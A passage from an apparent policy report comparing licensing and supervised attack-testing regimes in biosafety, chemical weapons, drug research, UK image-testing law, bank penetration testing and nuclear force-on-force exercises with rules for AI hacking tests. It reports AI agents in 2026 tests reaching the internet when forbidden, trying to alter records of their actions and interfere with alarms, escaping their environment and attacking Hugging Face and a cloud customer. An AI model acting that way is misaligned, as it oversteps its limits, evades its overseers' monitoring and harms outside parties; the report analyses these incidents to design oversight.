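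The EPA's definition of discovery would also suit tests. The 21 days start when any employee or agent of the company has a reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that AI agents were accessing the internet, which was forbidden. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to report this by mid-June, even if senior managers had not understood its importance. The rule might have prompted someone to ask whether the tests should continue, although it would not have required a report of the Hugging Face attack before it happened.

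A rule that rewards only prompt reporting does nothing about incidents that go unnoticed for months, as some of Anthropic's did. A larger penalty reduction for violations found through systematic audits, like the EPA's, would give developers a reason to read their transcripts.

Mandatory reporting could accidentally remove an existing incentive to disclose crimes voluntarily. The Justice Department's criminal division can decline to prosecute companies that voluntarily disclose their own crimes, cooperate and repair the damage. A disclosure does not count as voluntary if the company already had a duty to make it, and a similar EPA policy excludes violations found through legally required monitoring. To keep that incentive, a statute that requires developers to report escaped agents would need to say that a prompt and complete report still reduces the penalty.

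NIST would be well suited to receive confidential reports because it has no power to fine developers. But that would not reassure them unless the law also limited what NIST could pass to the FTC or prosecutors, as aviation rules do for reports to NASA. That protection should cover the report but not the underlying facts, so that a company whose server an agent had damaged could still use its own logs to claim compensation.

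## Licensed research on pathogens, chemical agents, drugs and illegal images

Reporting rules apply after a test has gone wrong, but in several other fields governments license dangerous research beforehand and make it a crime to do the same work without permission. The US rules on pathogens are the most detailed example. A British law on illegal images is the closest to the subject of this report, because it is meant to let developers test whether their own models can produce such images.

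### Pathogens: the select agent rules

A select agent is a pathogen or toxin that the US government lists as a severe threat to health or agriculture, such as Ebola virus or ricin. After someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress required laboratories that hold select agents to register with the government. The rules for human diseases, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2017), apply no matter who pays for the research. Knowingly possessing a select agent without the required registration carries up to five years in prison.

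A laboratory applies for a certificate from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service. It lists the agents, the planned work, the rooms and the people, and prepares plans for security, biosafety and emergencies. The certificate lasts up to three years and covers only what the application described. The laboratory may not add an agent or change its activities without the regulator's prior approval, which may depend on another inspection, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

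Each laboratory also appoints a Responsible Official, whom the Code of Federal Regulations defines as the person with the authority and control to ensure compliance. The official is not automatically guilty of every breach, but the appointment makes it hard for the laboratory to claim that nobody senior was in charge. OpenAI came close to claiming this when it said its leaders had not understood the early warning signs.

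Anyone given access to a select agent must first pass an FBI security risk assessment. The law bars several groups, including people convicted of serious crimes, unlawful drug users and most citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. Regulators denied access to 18 people in 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program (2025), which the two agencies run together. For the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, the laboratory must also judge whether each person is suitable and keep monitoring them for problems.

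Inspectors may arrive without warning. They issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, and the average report took 19 working days, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. 88% of the reports met the target of 30 working days.

Registration does not cover every experiment. Some need separate approval in advance, even in a registered laboratory with approved staff. The eCFR lists three kinds:

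- giving an agent resistance to a drug, if it is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control
- making DNA that carries the genes for extremely lethal toxins
- combining SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, with the genes that make the original SARS virus dangerous

The regulator can revoke its approval of an experiment, or suspend or revoke the whole registration, if the laboratory breaks the rules.

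If an agent escapes, goes missing or is stolen, the laboratory must notify the regulator immediately and send a full report within seven days. A "release" includes a staff member's possible infection, even if nobody falls ill and nothing leaves the building. In the late 2010s, laboratories usually reported well over 100 releases a year. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021) explains that the agencies must tell Congress each year how many reports they received. American AI laws set a much higher threshold for reporting, so regulators learn little from small failures.

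The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires staff themselves to tell the Responsible Official immediately about lost passwords, suspicious activity and any sign that someone has altered the inventory or the records of use. An equivalent rule for AI tests would have covered the attempts by OpenAI's agents to manipulate the record of their actions.

The statute set civil fines of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, and the limits rise with inflation. In 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease. The university did not report the infection until a watchdog group began asking for its records the following year. The CDC then suspended all of the university's select agent research, and in 2008 the university paid $1 million. The suspension probably hurt more than the fine, since a laboratory that cannot work loses grants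 and staff. Similarly, a developer that had to stop all its cyber tests for months might be unable to release a model.

### Dual-use research and private money

The select agent rules mainly control who holds a listed organism. US policy on dual-use research, whose results can be used for both protection and harm, addresses whether an experiment should go ahead. In May 2024 the White House published a single policy for such research, due to take effect a year later.

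The 2024 policy has two categories. Category 1 covers work with listed agents that could reasonably be expected to produce one of nine outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. Category 2 covers work that could make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. The lead researcher identifies the risk, a committee at the institution reviews it, and the funding agency must approve a plan to reduce it before the experiment begins. Category 2 work also needs review at the federal department level. The main penalty is loss of funding.

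President Trump signed an order on May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. He told agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful or more contagious, until a new policy was ready. The White House science office had 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. In the meantime the National Institutes of Health (NIH) told researchers to identify such work and suspended dozens of projects, although nobody had fully defined what the suspension covered. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement, and it is unclear whether one was in force at the end of 2026.

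A policy that works through grants does not cover research that no grant pays for. A dispute in 2022 showed that it can be unclear, even at a university, which research that is. Researchers at Boston University had combined parts of two variants of SARS-CoV-2, and NIH officials complained that they should have heard about the experiments first. The university replied that NIH money had not paid for the experiments, and that its own biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved them. The city's approval did not depend on who was paying, so it covered work that the federal reviewers had not seen.

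A private laboratory that takes no federal money and uses no select agent can avoid both federal systems. The 2025 order called for a strategy to close this gap, including proposals for legislation if the government lacked the power to act. AI developers would fall into the same gap, because they pay for most of their tests themselves. A condition in government contracts could cover developers that sell to the government, but only a rule that applies to the activity itself, as the select agent rules do, would cover all developers.

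### Chemical agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans toxic chemicals unless the holder has a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include research, medicine, industry and protection against chemical weapons. Testing gas masks, for example, does not justify holding a tonne of nerve agent.

For the most dangerous substances, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX, the convention adds fixed limits. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total for permitted purposes. What a laboratory may do depends on how much it makes in a year:

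| Amount made in a year | Rule for research, medical or pharmaceutical work |
|---|---|
| Less than 100 grams | No declaration or international inspection |
| More than 100 grams, up to 10 kilograms | The government must approve and declare the facility, which is open to inspection |
| More than 10 kilograms | Only at the country's single small-scale facility, under stricter inspection |

A university that makes 60 grams of a listed agent while developing an antidote need not declare the work under the convention. If it plans to make 150 grams the next year, it first needs its government's approval, and the government must tell the international inspectors. The rules for work on protection are stricter than the table suggests, because the exemption for small amounts does not apply to such work.

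The treaty binds governments, so each country needs its own criminal law for people and companies. In the United States, a person who knowingly makes or possesses a chemical weapon can receive any term of imprisonment, or life if someone dies. The national government, rather than the treaty's inspectors, has the power to withdraw approval, and other countries can put pressure on a government that refuses to do so.

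These limits don't cover designs that exist only on a computer. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug company reported that they had changed a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including VX and others that the model predicted would be more toxic. The researchers made none of them, so they had nothing to weigh or declare. Their test resembled a cyber-capability test in case A, because a company measured what its own model could do on its own computers and the dangerous product was information.

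### Controlled drugs

The US government classes drugs such as heroin, LSD and psilocybin as Schedule I, which means it considers them to have a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. To study one, a researcher must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The health department first reviews the researcher's qualifications and the scientific merit of the protocol, and consults the Justice Department about preventing theft. The protocol specifies the drug, the amount, the location and the security arrangements.

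The permission covers only the drugs and amounts approved. A researcher with approval for 10 grams of psilocybin who needs 15 must ask for the extra 5, and cannot use the same approval to study LSD. The researcher must also store the drugs in a locked cabinet or safe and keep records that account for them. The person named on the registration is responsible for all of this. Researchers renew the registration every year, and the DEA can revoke it or, if there is an imminent danger to the public, suspend it immediately.

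Scientists had long complained that the process delayed useful research. In July 2025 Congress created a faster route for certain federally funded or federally reviewed studies. A researcher who already has a suitable registration can generally begin 30 days after sending a notice. AI tests would need a similar route, because a developer may change its tools every week and could not wait for a new review each time.

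### The British permission to test for illegal images

A developer in Britain that tests whether its model can produce child abuse images may commit a serious offence if the model produces one. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that the ban on indecent photographs of children has covered realistic computer-made images since 1994. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that the law either blocks companies from testing for such material or exposes them to significant risk, so they cannot check whether their safeguards work.

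The government first proposed a narrow power to authorise tests for child abuse images. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, explained that its replacement would also cover extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent and advice on grooming children (*Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, 2025). He told the House of Lords that testers risked prosecution if they created illegal images (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

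The final text is in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), in force since June 29. Under section 111, the Secretary of State "may by regulations provide defences" for people authorised to test technology. The section protects no one until ministers write regulations, get both Houses of Parliament to approve them, and then authorise particular testers. Ministers do not appear to have made any regulations by late 2026, so a developer that ran such a test would have no defence under section 111.

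The Act does not specify what qualifications a tester needs. The government's memorandum mentions officials in the Home Office and other departments, which could include AISI. Ministers have also said that AI developers and child-protection bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation could qualify, according to The Independent's *Law change set to allow AI testing to prevent creation of*. This is far more generous than the reported British plan for security researchers.

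An authorised tester may investigate whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or test whether it can be used that way. The defence can cover anything done "in the course of, or in connection with" such tests. That wording is wide enough to cover generating and storing the results, although the regulations may narrow it.

The conditions have not been set yet and may appear in the regulations or in each authorisation. Hanson promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards", and the UK government said it would ask experts how to protect sensitive data and stop illegal images leaking. Regulations can let the Secretary of State change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and can create an offence of breaking its conditions, punishable only by a fine. The Secretary of State may also charge testers for the cost of the scheme. Parliament does not vote on individual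 authorisations. The government argued that this would let ministers act quickly when testers or technology change.

Section 111 does not require a company to name a responsible person, but individuals can be liable under section 72. That section makes it an offence, with a maximum sentence of five years, to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool for creating child abuse images. If a company commits the offence, a director or manager who consented to it or knowingly let it happen is also guilty. Section 72 was not yet in force in August 2026. A safety tester might try to use its defence for acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but that defence covers only the tool, not the images it produces.

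Section 112 lists the offences for which ministers can provide a defence. The list includes possessing or publishing pornographic images of strangulation, but omits two related offences, on images of sex between relatives and of sexual activity with someone who is or pretends to be under 16. All three offences came into force on November 6, according to PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026). A tester who produced an image covered by one of the omitted offences could still argue that they had a legitimate reason to possess it, but would have to prove that in court. Ministers can add offences to the list by regulation.

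### Comparing image tests with case A

In both an image test and a case A test, a developer asks its own model to do something harmful, on its own computers, to find out whether it can. The law treats the two tests very differently because a developer can authorise an attack on its own machine, but nobody can consent to the creation of a child abuse image. The image is illegal even if the computer is sealed and the developer deletes the image an hour later.

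The British power therefore solves a problem that closed hacking tests mostly do not have. A similar permission could remove the small remaining doubt about exploits under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, the offence of making or supplying hacking tools, but the conditions attached to it would be more valuable. For example, a government could refuse to authorise a tester that had not shown that its test environment was sealed, although it would first need to make unlicensed tests illegal.

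The image rules would help much less in case D. Suppose a model in an authorised image test gets online and posts an illegal image on a stranger's website. The regulations could provide a defence for publishing the image, since section 112 lists several publication offences. But the developer would probably have broken a condition against leaks and might lose its authorisation. If the model had hacked the website to post the image, section 111 could not excuse the hacking, because section 112 lists no hacking offence.

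The power to amend the list, read literally, might let ministers add a hacking offence. But the government told Parliament that it wanted this power to keep up with changes to the law on prohibited images, so a court would probably reject such a use. A hacking offence would also fit badly because the defence covers tests of whether a technology can create prohibited material, and breaking into a computer does not create any.

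| | Select agents (US) | Most dangerous chemicals (treaty) | Schedule I drugs (US) | Illegal-image tests (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives permission | CDC or the Agriculture Department | The national government | DEA, after a health department review | Secretary of State, once regulations exist |
| What is limited | Agents, people, places and certain experiments | Purpose and quantity | Drug, quantity, protocol and place | Purpose, plus conditions not yet written |
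| Who is personally answerable | Responsible Official; anyone who possesses an agent illegally | Individuals, under national criminal law | The registered researcher | The authorised tester; managers under section 72, once in force |
| What ends permission | Expiry, suspension or revocation | Withdrawal of government approval | Yearly expiry, suspension or revocation | Suspension or withdrawal |

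### Nothing to count

Chemical and drug rules rely heavily on quantities, which have no useful equivalent in software. One copy of a working exploit can do as much damage as a thousand, because anyone who has it can make more. A regulator could track how many people can use an unfiltered model, how many agents run at once and which machines hold the weights, but it would mostly have to rely on the developer's logs. A drug inspector can detect missing stock by weighing what is in the safe and comparing it with the records. A similar check wouldn't reveal that someone had copied a file, because the original would still be there.

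The pathogen rules exempt small amounts of toxins. A researcher may hold up to one milligram of botulinum toxin without registering, for example, though a supplier must record who receives an exempt toxin and why they need it, according to CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal regulations. Viruses have no exemption by weight, because a tiny sample can grow into a large one. The rules for viruses instead rely on containment, approved staff and approved experiments, which suits software better than a limit on quantity.

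Even physical control is imperfect. People have found select agents at least 100 times in places that were not registered to hold them, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, a training site's summary of a federal notice. In 2014, for instance, a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room near Washington. A regulator would find copies of a model even harder to track, and could not recall a model that its maker had published. Licensing could work for the few companies that hold the most capable unreleased models, but it would do little about a smaller model that anyone can download and train to hack.

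### A hazard that acts by itself

Heroin stays in a safe until somebody removes it. A virus can escape without help, but it does not look for a way out or interfere with the alarm, and OpenAI's agents tried to do both. Inspection before a test is therefore not enough. Somebody must also watch the model during the run, using records the model cannot alter, and have the authority to stop the run.

The rule on restricted experiments is probably the best part of the pathogen system to copy, because it applies according to what researchers plan to do rather than how much material they hold. A version for AI could require developers to get approval before giving an unfiltered model both hacking tools and internet access, or before restarting a test from which a model has escaped. Developers could run most case A tests under a general registration.

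These rules would have affected the 2026 tests in different ways. AISI would have needed approval because it planned to connect its agents to the internet. OpenAI's test and those at Irregular were supposed to be offline, so a rule about planned internet access would not have covered them. The rule on restarts would have applied to OpenAI when it resumed testing after its package server was compromised. At Irregular, an inspector who checked the network before the first run might have found the open connection.

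A serious objection is that inspections may be too slow. If inspectors had visited OpenAI on July 6, the first working day after the compromise, and taken the 19 working days that an average select agent report takes, their report would have arrived at the end of July, after the agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. Requiring OpenAI to stop testing until the regulator agreed would have prevented the attack however slow the report was, but it would also have halted the tests for most of the month. A regulator could reduce the delay by approving a type of test once and requiring only a short notice for each new version.

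Licensing could also discourage tests that protect the public. The British image laws, for example, made the test itself a crime, so developers could not check their own safeguards. A licence for hacking tests would discourage fewer useful tests if it were required only for dangerous set-ups and closed tests remained legal without one.

A licence would not cover a victim's costs either. Registration lets a laboratory possess a virus but does not stop anyone the virus infects from suing it for negligence. A developer whose licensed cyber test reached a stranger's computer could face the same kind of claim.

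## Adversarial tests supervised by regulators in finance and nuclear power

Regulators in finance and nuclear power supervise simulated attacks on the companies they regulate. At their direction, hired hackers break into the live systems of banks, and teams posing as terrorists attack operating nuclear plants. The rules for these exercises are a good model for case C, a test on a live network with its owner's consent. They are less helpful for case D, because the owner of the system that the AI model enters has not consented.

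### Which financial companies must face an attack

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial companies since January 2025. Most only have to run ordinary security tests, at least once a year for critical systems, according to *DORA*, a page by the Austrian supervisor FMA. The most important companies must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate a real group of attackers and target live systems. Article 26 requires this at least every three years, though a supervisor can ask for more or fewer tests, according to *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), Springlex's online copy of the article.

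The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). They follow TIBER-EU, a framework published by the European Central Bank in 2018 that countries could choose to adopt. The regulation covers the largest banks and insurers, clearing houses, major exchanges, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the past two years. Authorities can excuse a company if the test isn't justified. The regulation warns that an attack on live systems can crash them or destroy, alter or expose data.

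Britain has had a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014. Regulators choose firms as part of their normal supervision, but can also call for a test after an incident, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*.

### Preparing the test

A small control team inside the bank manages the test. Only the team and top management know about it among the bank's staff, because defenders who expect an attack would be more alert than usual. Participants use a code name where possible. If the bank's defenders detect the testers and start treating the intrusion as a real crime, the control team has to contain the response.

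The control team lead is responsible for running the test and can suspend it if it threatens data, equipment or critical services at the bank, its suppliers or other financial companies. Britain's rule is broader, because the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* lets the control group order a temporary halt at any time if it is worried about damage or disruption.

Under the EU rules, the bank has six months from the authority's first notice to submit a scope document. The document lists every critical function and explains why the test includes or excludes it. For each system to be attacked, it names any outside supplier and the countries where the bank uses the system. The authority and the bank's management body must both approve the document, so senior managers would struggle to claim afterwards that they did not know what the testers would attack.

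A team of outside testers needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. Together they must have worked on five earlier assignments, and their firm must supply five references. The firm must also have professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. The bank may not hire testers whom the authority considers unqualified. In exceptional circumstances, however, it can use people who miss some of the criteria if it takes measures to offset the extra risk.

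Under DORA, a bank can use its own staff as testers if the authority agrees, but it must use outside testers for every third test. The biggest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must use outside testers every time. The firm that researches likely attackers must always be external.

Britain relies more on accreditation. Firms that carry out CBEST tests must employ people who have passed exams set by CREST, a professional body for security testers. A bank must report testers who manipulate the results, and testers must report a bank they suspect of leaving weak systems out of the test, warning its security staff or pressing for a favourable report. Outside evaluators of AI models could benefit from a similar duty, since they depend on developers for access and future work.

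### From threat intelligence to attestation

The EU process has six stages:

| Stage | What happens | Who approves | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The bank forms the control team, sets the scope and hires testers | The bank's management body and the authority approve the scope | Scope due within 6 months of the notice |
| Threat intelligence | An outside firm studies likely attackers and proposes scenarios | The authority approves the report | Usually about 4 weeks |
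| Live attack | Testers attack working systems | The control team and the authority approve the plan | At least 12 weeks |
| Closure | Testers and defenders write reports and replay the attack | The authority checks that the reports are complete | Testers' report within 4 weeks; defenders' report and replay within 10 |
| Remediation | The bank summarises the findings and plans repairs | The authority approves the summary | Within 8 weeks of the authority accepting the reports |
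| Attestation | The authority confirms that the test met the rules | The authority | No fixed deadline |

During the threat-intelligence stage, the outside firm looks for things a real attacker could use, such as leaked passwords, unpatched software and web addresses that people could mistake for the bank's own. The control team lead then picks at least three scenarios, which together must include attempts to interrupt a service, corrupt data and steal confidential information.

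The testers turn the scenarios into a plan that lists permitted and forbidden techniques, including ethical limits on deceiving staff. They may not destroy equipment without permission, deliberately interrupt critical functions or add systems outside the scope. They try to reach agreed "flags", as in a capture-the-flag puzzle, but these flags are important targets in the bank's own systems.

The live attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and the testers report at least weekly to the control team and the authority's test managers. Both must approve any change to the targets. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can test the defences further in. Under CBEST, if an attack would be too destructive to carry out, the control group may let the testers reach a position from which they could launch it and stop there.

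Afterwards the testers must remove their malware, shut down the software they used to control it, securely delete the passwords they obtained and tell the bank which accounts they compromised. The defenders officially learn that the attack was a test only after the testers have done this.

If the attack ended on March 31, the testers' report would be due by April 28. The defenders would have until June 9 to submit theirs and replay the attack with the testers. If the authority accepted both reports on June 16, the bank's summary and repair plan would be due by August 11. In the plan, the bank has to explain the cause of each weakness and who in the bank is responsible for fixing it.

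The attestation records that the test met the rules, so that authorities in other EU countries can accept it instead of ordering their own. A bank might not receive one if it had told its defenders about the test, but could receive one even if the testers captured every flag. CBEST isn't a pass/fail test either. British supervisors follow up on the repairs, which can take six to 12 months or longer.

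### Suppliers and their other customers

Banks run many critical functions on computers owned by cloud companies and other suppliers, so a bank's consent does not cover everything in the test. DORA makes the bank responsible for getting suppliers to take part. Suppliers' staff can join the control team. Banks that share a supplier can hold a pooled test, in which at least one scenario must include the supplier's own systems.

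Attacking a supplier may also affect its other customers. If the test could harm the service or data confidentiality of customers outside DORA, Article 26 lets the bank and the supplier agree that the supplier will hire the testers for a pooled test, which covers several banks. One of the banks still directs the test, but the supplier, which knows where its other customers' data is, has more control over how the testers work.

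The same problem arises in case C if a client asks a developer to test a network that runs partly in the cloud. A scope document that named only the client's systems would leave out bystanders such as the Modal customer whose application OpenAI's agents took over. Naming the suppliers too would at least prompt someone to ask who else used them.

### What the latest British tests found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*, published in January 2026 (A&O Shearman, *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report*, 2026), covers 13 tests. The testers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. The report doesn't give the number of failed attempts, so we can't tell from this figure how well the firms defended themselves overall.

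The weaknesses were mostly familiar. Some firms had unpatched systems or weak passwords. Staff kept login details in spreadsheets and shared folders, and some helpdesks did little to check who was calling. Poor separation between parts of a network, including between development and live systems, could let an intruder reach more sensitive machines. The most common scenarios involved compromised suppliers, malicious insiders and attempts to trick staff.

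These firms are important and closely supervised, so many other companies probably have worse defences. An AI agent may therefore not need an unknown flaw to get into a real company. CBEST also tests whether anyone notices an intrusion, which AISI's undefended simulated networks cannot do. This is a good argument for allowing some case C tests, because without them developers may misjudge how a model would perform against a real company.

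### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests the guards at nuclear plants by staging armed attacks, which it calls force-on-force exercises. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress required these exercises in section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act. The NRC must evaluate each plant's security at least every three years and report the results to Congress every year.

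The mock attackers have the numbers, weapons and tactics of the "design-basis threat", the NRC's description of the attack that a plant must be able to repel. They try to reach and disable a "target set", a combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or drain the spent fuel pool. The nuclear industry supplies the attackers, who are trained security officers, and the NRC sets standards for them.

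The NRC tells the plant about the mock attack in advance, mainly for safety, because a guard who mistook it for a real attack might shoot someone. This warning makes the guards less likely to be surprised than a bank's defenders. During the exercise, both sides use laser equipment to simulate gunfire, controllers oversee the fighting, and a second group of armed guards stays out of the exercise to protect the plant from a real attack.

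In 2025 the NRC carried out 18 of these inspections, 17 at power plants and one at a plant that processes nuclear fuel, according to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. The NRC rated 30 of the 33 exercises effective, one marginal and two ineffective. Three more were cancelled. The public version of the report does not identify the plants that did badly, because naming them would help real attackers.

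The NRC expects a plant with a serious weakness to put temporary protection in place before the inspectors leave. It then grades its findings by how much they matter for security. The plant only has to fix a minor problem, but more serious ones lead to extra inspections and other measures, up to an order to shut the plant down. The NRC can also impose fines and suspend or revoke a licence.

The NRC staff's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposed changes to the programme, and the commission told the staff to make many of them. Most changes to the NRC's wider system for overseeing reactors were due to take effect on July 1. The NRC says the aim was to remove duplication and unnecessary burdens. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Edwin Lyman, a long-standing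 critic, says the NRC will phase out its own exercises and only watch those run by the plants, which he compares to professional wrestling. He argues that the resulting conflicts of interest violate the commission's mandate from Congress.

Two cases support Lyman's worry about conflicts of interest. In 2004 the nuclear industry hired the security company Wackenhut to supply mock attackers, although Wackenhut also guarded about half of US nuclear power plants. The same year, the Energy Department's inspector general reported that guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee had seen computer simulations of the planned attacks before a 2003 test. The inspector general concluded that the test results were unreliable. The NRC does not regulate Y-12, but the case shows how easily an organisation can spoil a test of itself. AI developers have a similar conflict when they choose the evaluator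 and set the terms of its work.

### Bank stress tests

A bank stress test simulates an economic crisis on paper, so it cannot damage a live system. In the United States, the Federal Reserve writes the scenario and calculates how much capital each large bank would lose. It uses the result directly in setting how much capital the bank must hold.

Suppose a bank's capital falls from 13% of its risk-weighted assets to 9.5% in the scenario. The Fed adds a year of planned dividends, say 0.5 percentage points, to the 3.5-point loss, so the bank needs a buffer of 4% on top of its basic minimum. If the bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, that buffer is $20 billion, compared with $12.5 billion at the lowest permitted buffer of 2.5%. If its capital falls into the buffer, limits on dividends and bonuses apply automatically.

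Threat-led penetration tests have no similar consequence. If a bank lost money for each flag the testers captured, it would have a reason to narrow the scope and hire weaker testers. The Fed can attach financial consequences to its test results because it controls the scenario and the calculation. A law that automatically restricted AI models above a certain hacking score would give developers a similar reason to weaken their tests, so a government agency would have to choose the tasks, as in the federal tests of AI models. If developers chose them, they could avoid the restrictions by giving the model less time or fewer tools.

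### The arrests in Iowa

Shortly after midnight on September 11, 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn set off an alarm inside the Dallas County courthouse in Adel, Iowa. They worked for Coalfire, a company that Iowa's state court administration had hired to test the security of its buildings and computers. They waited for the sheriff's deputies and showed them a letter of authorisation.

Sheriff Chad Leonard's office arrested both men despite the letter. He said the courthouse belonged to the county, so the state had no authority to approve a break-in. The men spent the night in jail and faced charges of burglary and possessing burglary tools. State court officials then said they had not intended the test to include forced entry, although their contract with Coalfire covered physical access to the buildings.

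Iowa's chief justice apologised to state senators the following month. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass, then dropped them in January 2020. The two men sued, and in January 2026 the county agreed to pay them $600,000. No court decided whether the state could authorise entry to the county's building.

The state controlled the court system but not the courthouse, and the parties to the contract understood its testing methods differently. Either problem could arise in case C. A company's head of security might sign for a server that belongs to a subsidiary, or agree to a "full test" without realising that an AI agent will send deceptive emails to staff. CBEST guards against the first mistake by requiring the bank to confirm that it has suitable contracts before the test goes ahead, and by requiring the testers to have permission for every system in scope so that they do not breach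 the Computer Misuse Act. The EU's test plan addresses the second by listing forbidden techniques.

The two testers had a strong defence because they honestly believed they had permission. That defence may have helped to end the prosecution, but it did not prevent their arrest, so checking who owns each system before the test is safer than relying on it. It also helps to agree on someone the owner's security staff can call at any hour, because an AI agent that sets off an alarm at night cannot show them a letter of authorisation.

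### Case C: what developers could borrow

Most of the financial rules would work for an AI test on a consenting owner's live network. The owner and the tester would list the systems, forbidden techniques and dates in writing, and someone with authority over each system would sign. One named person would be responsible for the test and able to stop it. The tester would carry insurance and clean up afterwards. The parties can agree to all of this in a contract, without a new statute.

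Tests of AI models would have to be faster than these. A CBEST test takes nine to 12 months on average. An EU test that used all the time allowed for setting the scope, writing the reports and planning repairs would take more than a year, even with the shortest permitted attack. A developer might release several models in that time. It could avoid much of the delay by getting a single approval for a network, a set of tools and a set of limits, then testing each new model under that approval.

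Weekly reports would also be far too slow. The whole Hugging Face incident, from the agents' escape to the end of the attack, could have happened between two weekly meetings. The person who can stop an AI test needs to see what the agents are doing as it happens, or have software that pauses the agents when they leave the agreed systems.

The financial rules are also written for human testers. An experienced tester understands an instruction such as "don't disrupt payments", can ask if it is unclear, and risks prosecution or losing their career if they ignore it. An AI agent may read the same instruction too literally or find a way around it, and nobody can prosecute it. The limits on an agent's scope therefore have to be technical, such as a network that can reach only the approved addresses. An experience requirement still makes sense for the staff who supervise the agents, but five years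 of testing banks' security is little evidence that someone can control several hundred copies of a model.

Sinha and colleagues argue that testers of AI systems should adopt the established methods of cybersecurity teams. They acknowledge the objection that AI is too different and that those methods could impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing technology. They answer that real attackers don't care whether a weakness is in the AI or in the ordinary software around it. This is persuasive for tests of AI products, but less so when the AI is the attacker. For that case, they suggest that the closest comparison is an insider threat, a trusted employee who turns against the organisation. They wrote in 2025 that misaligned systems seemed to pose very little risk, which is harder to defend after the incidents of 2026. The insider comparison has held up better, because it implies that a tester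 should restrict and monitor its own model as well as the target.

### Case D: what a supervisor cannot approve

Testers need permission from the owner of each system they attack, even when a regulator has approved the test. This includes tests under CBEST, which the regulator leads. If CBEST testers strayed into the network of a company outside the agreed scope, the Bank of England's involvement would be no defence to that company's complaint.

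Supervision could still make case D less likely. EU banks have to consider how a test might affect third parties, and their threat-intelligence firm must look for web addresses that resemble the bank's own. A similar search before the tests at Irregular would probably have found the fictional targets that shared a name with real ones, and someone could have renamed them before a model attacked anything.

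A named person with the power to stop the test might have helped at OpenAI, where the staff on duty advised in June that a suspicious ExploitGym run could continue. Under the financial rules, the control team lead would have had to keep assessing the risks to outsiders and could have suspended the test. The lead might have made the same mistake, but it would have been clear whose decision it was. A regulator's sign-off might have mattered more after the package server was compromised in July, because the regulator would have had less reason than OpenAI to hurry the restart.

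Compulsory insurance could help victims if the evaluator that caused the damage were too small to pay. But liability insurance generally pays only what the insured company legally owes. If negligence law does not compensate a victim for the cost of investigating a break-in, the evaluator's insurer won't either, unless the policy promises to pay outsiders regardless of fault. Insurers might also exclude harm from AI agents or charge a great deal to cover it, since they have only a few months of incidents to estimate the risk from. An insurer that offered cover would probably want to inspect the test environment first, and could refuse to insure a developer whose model had just escaped.
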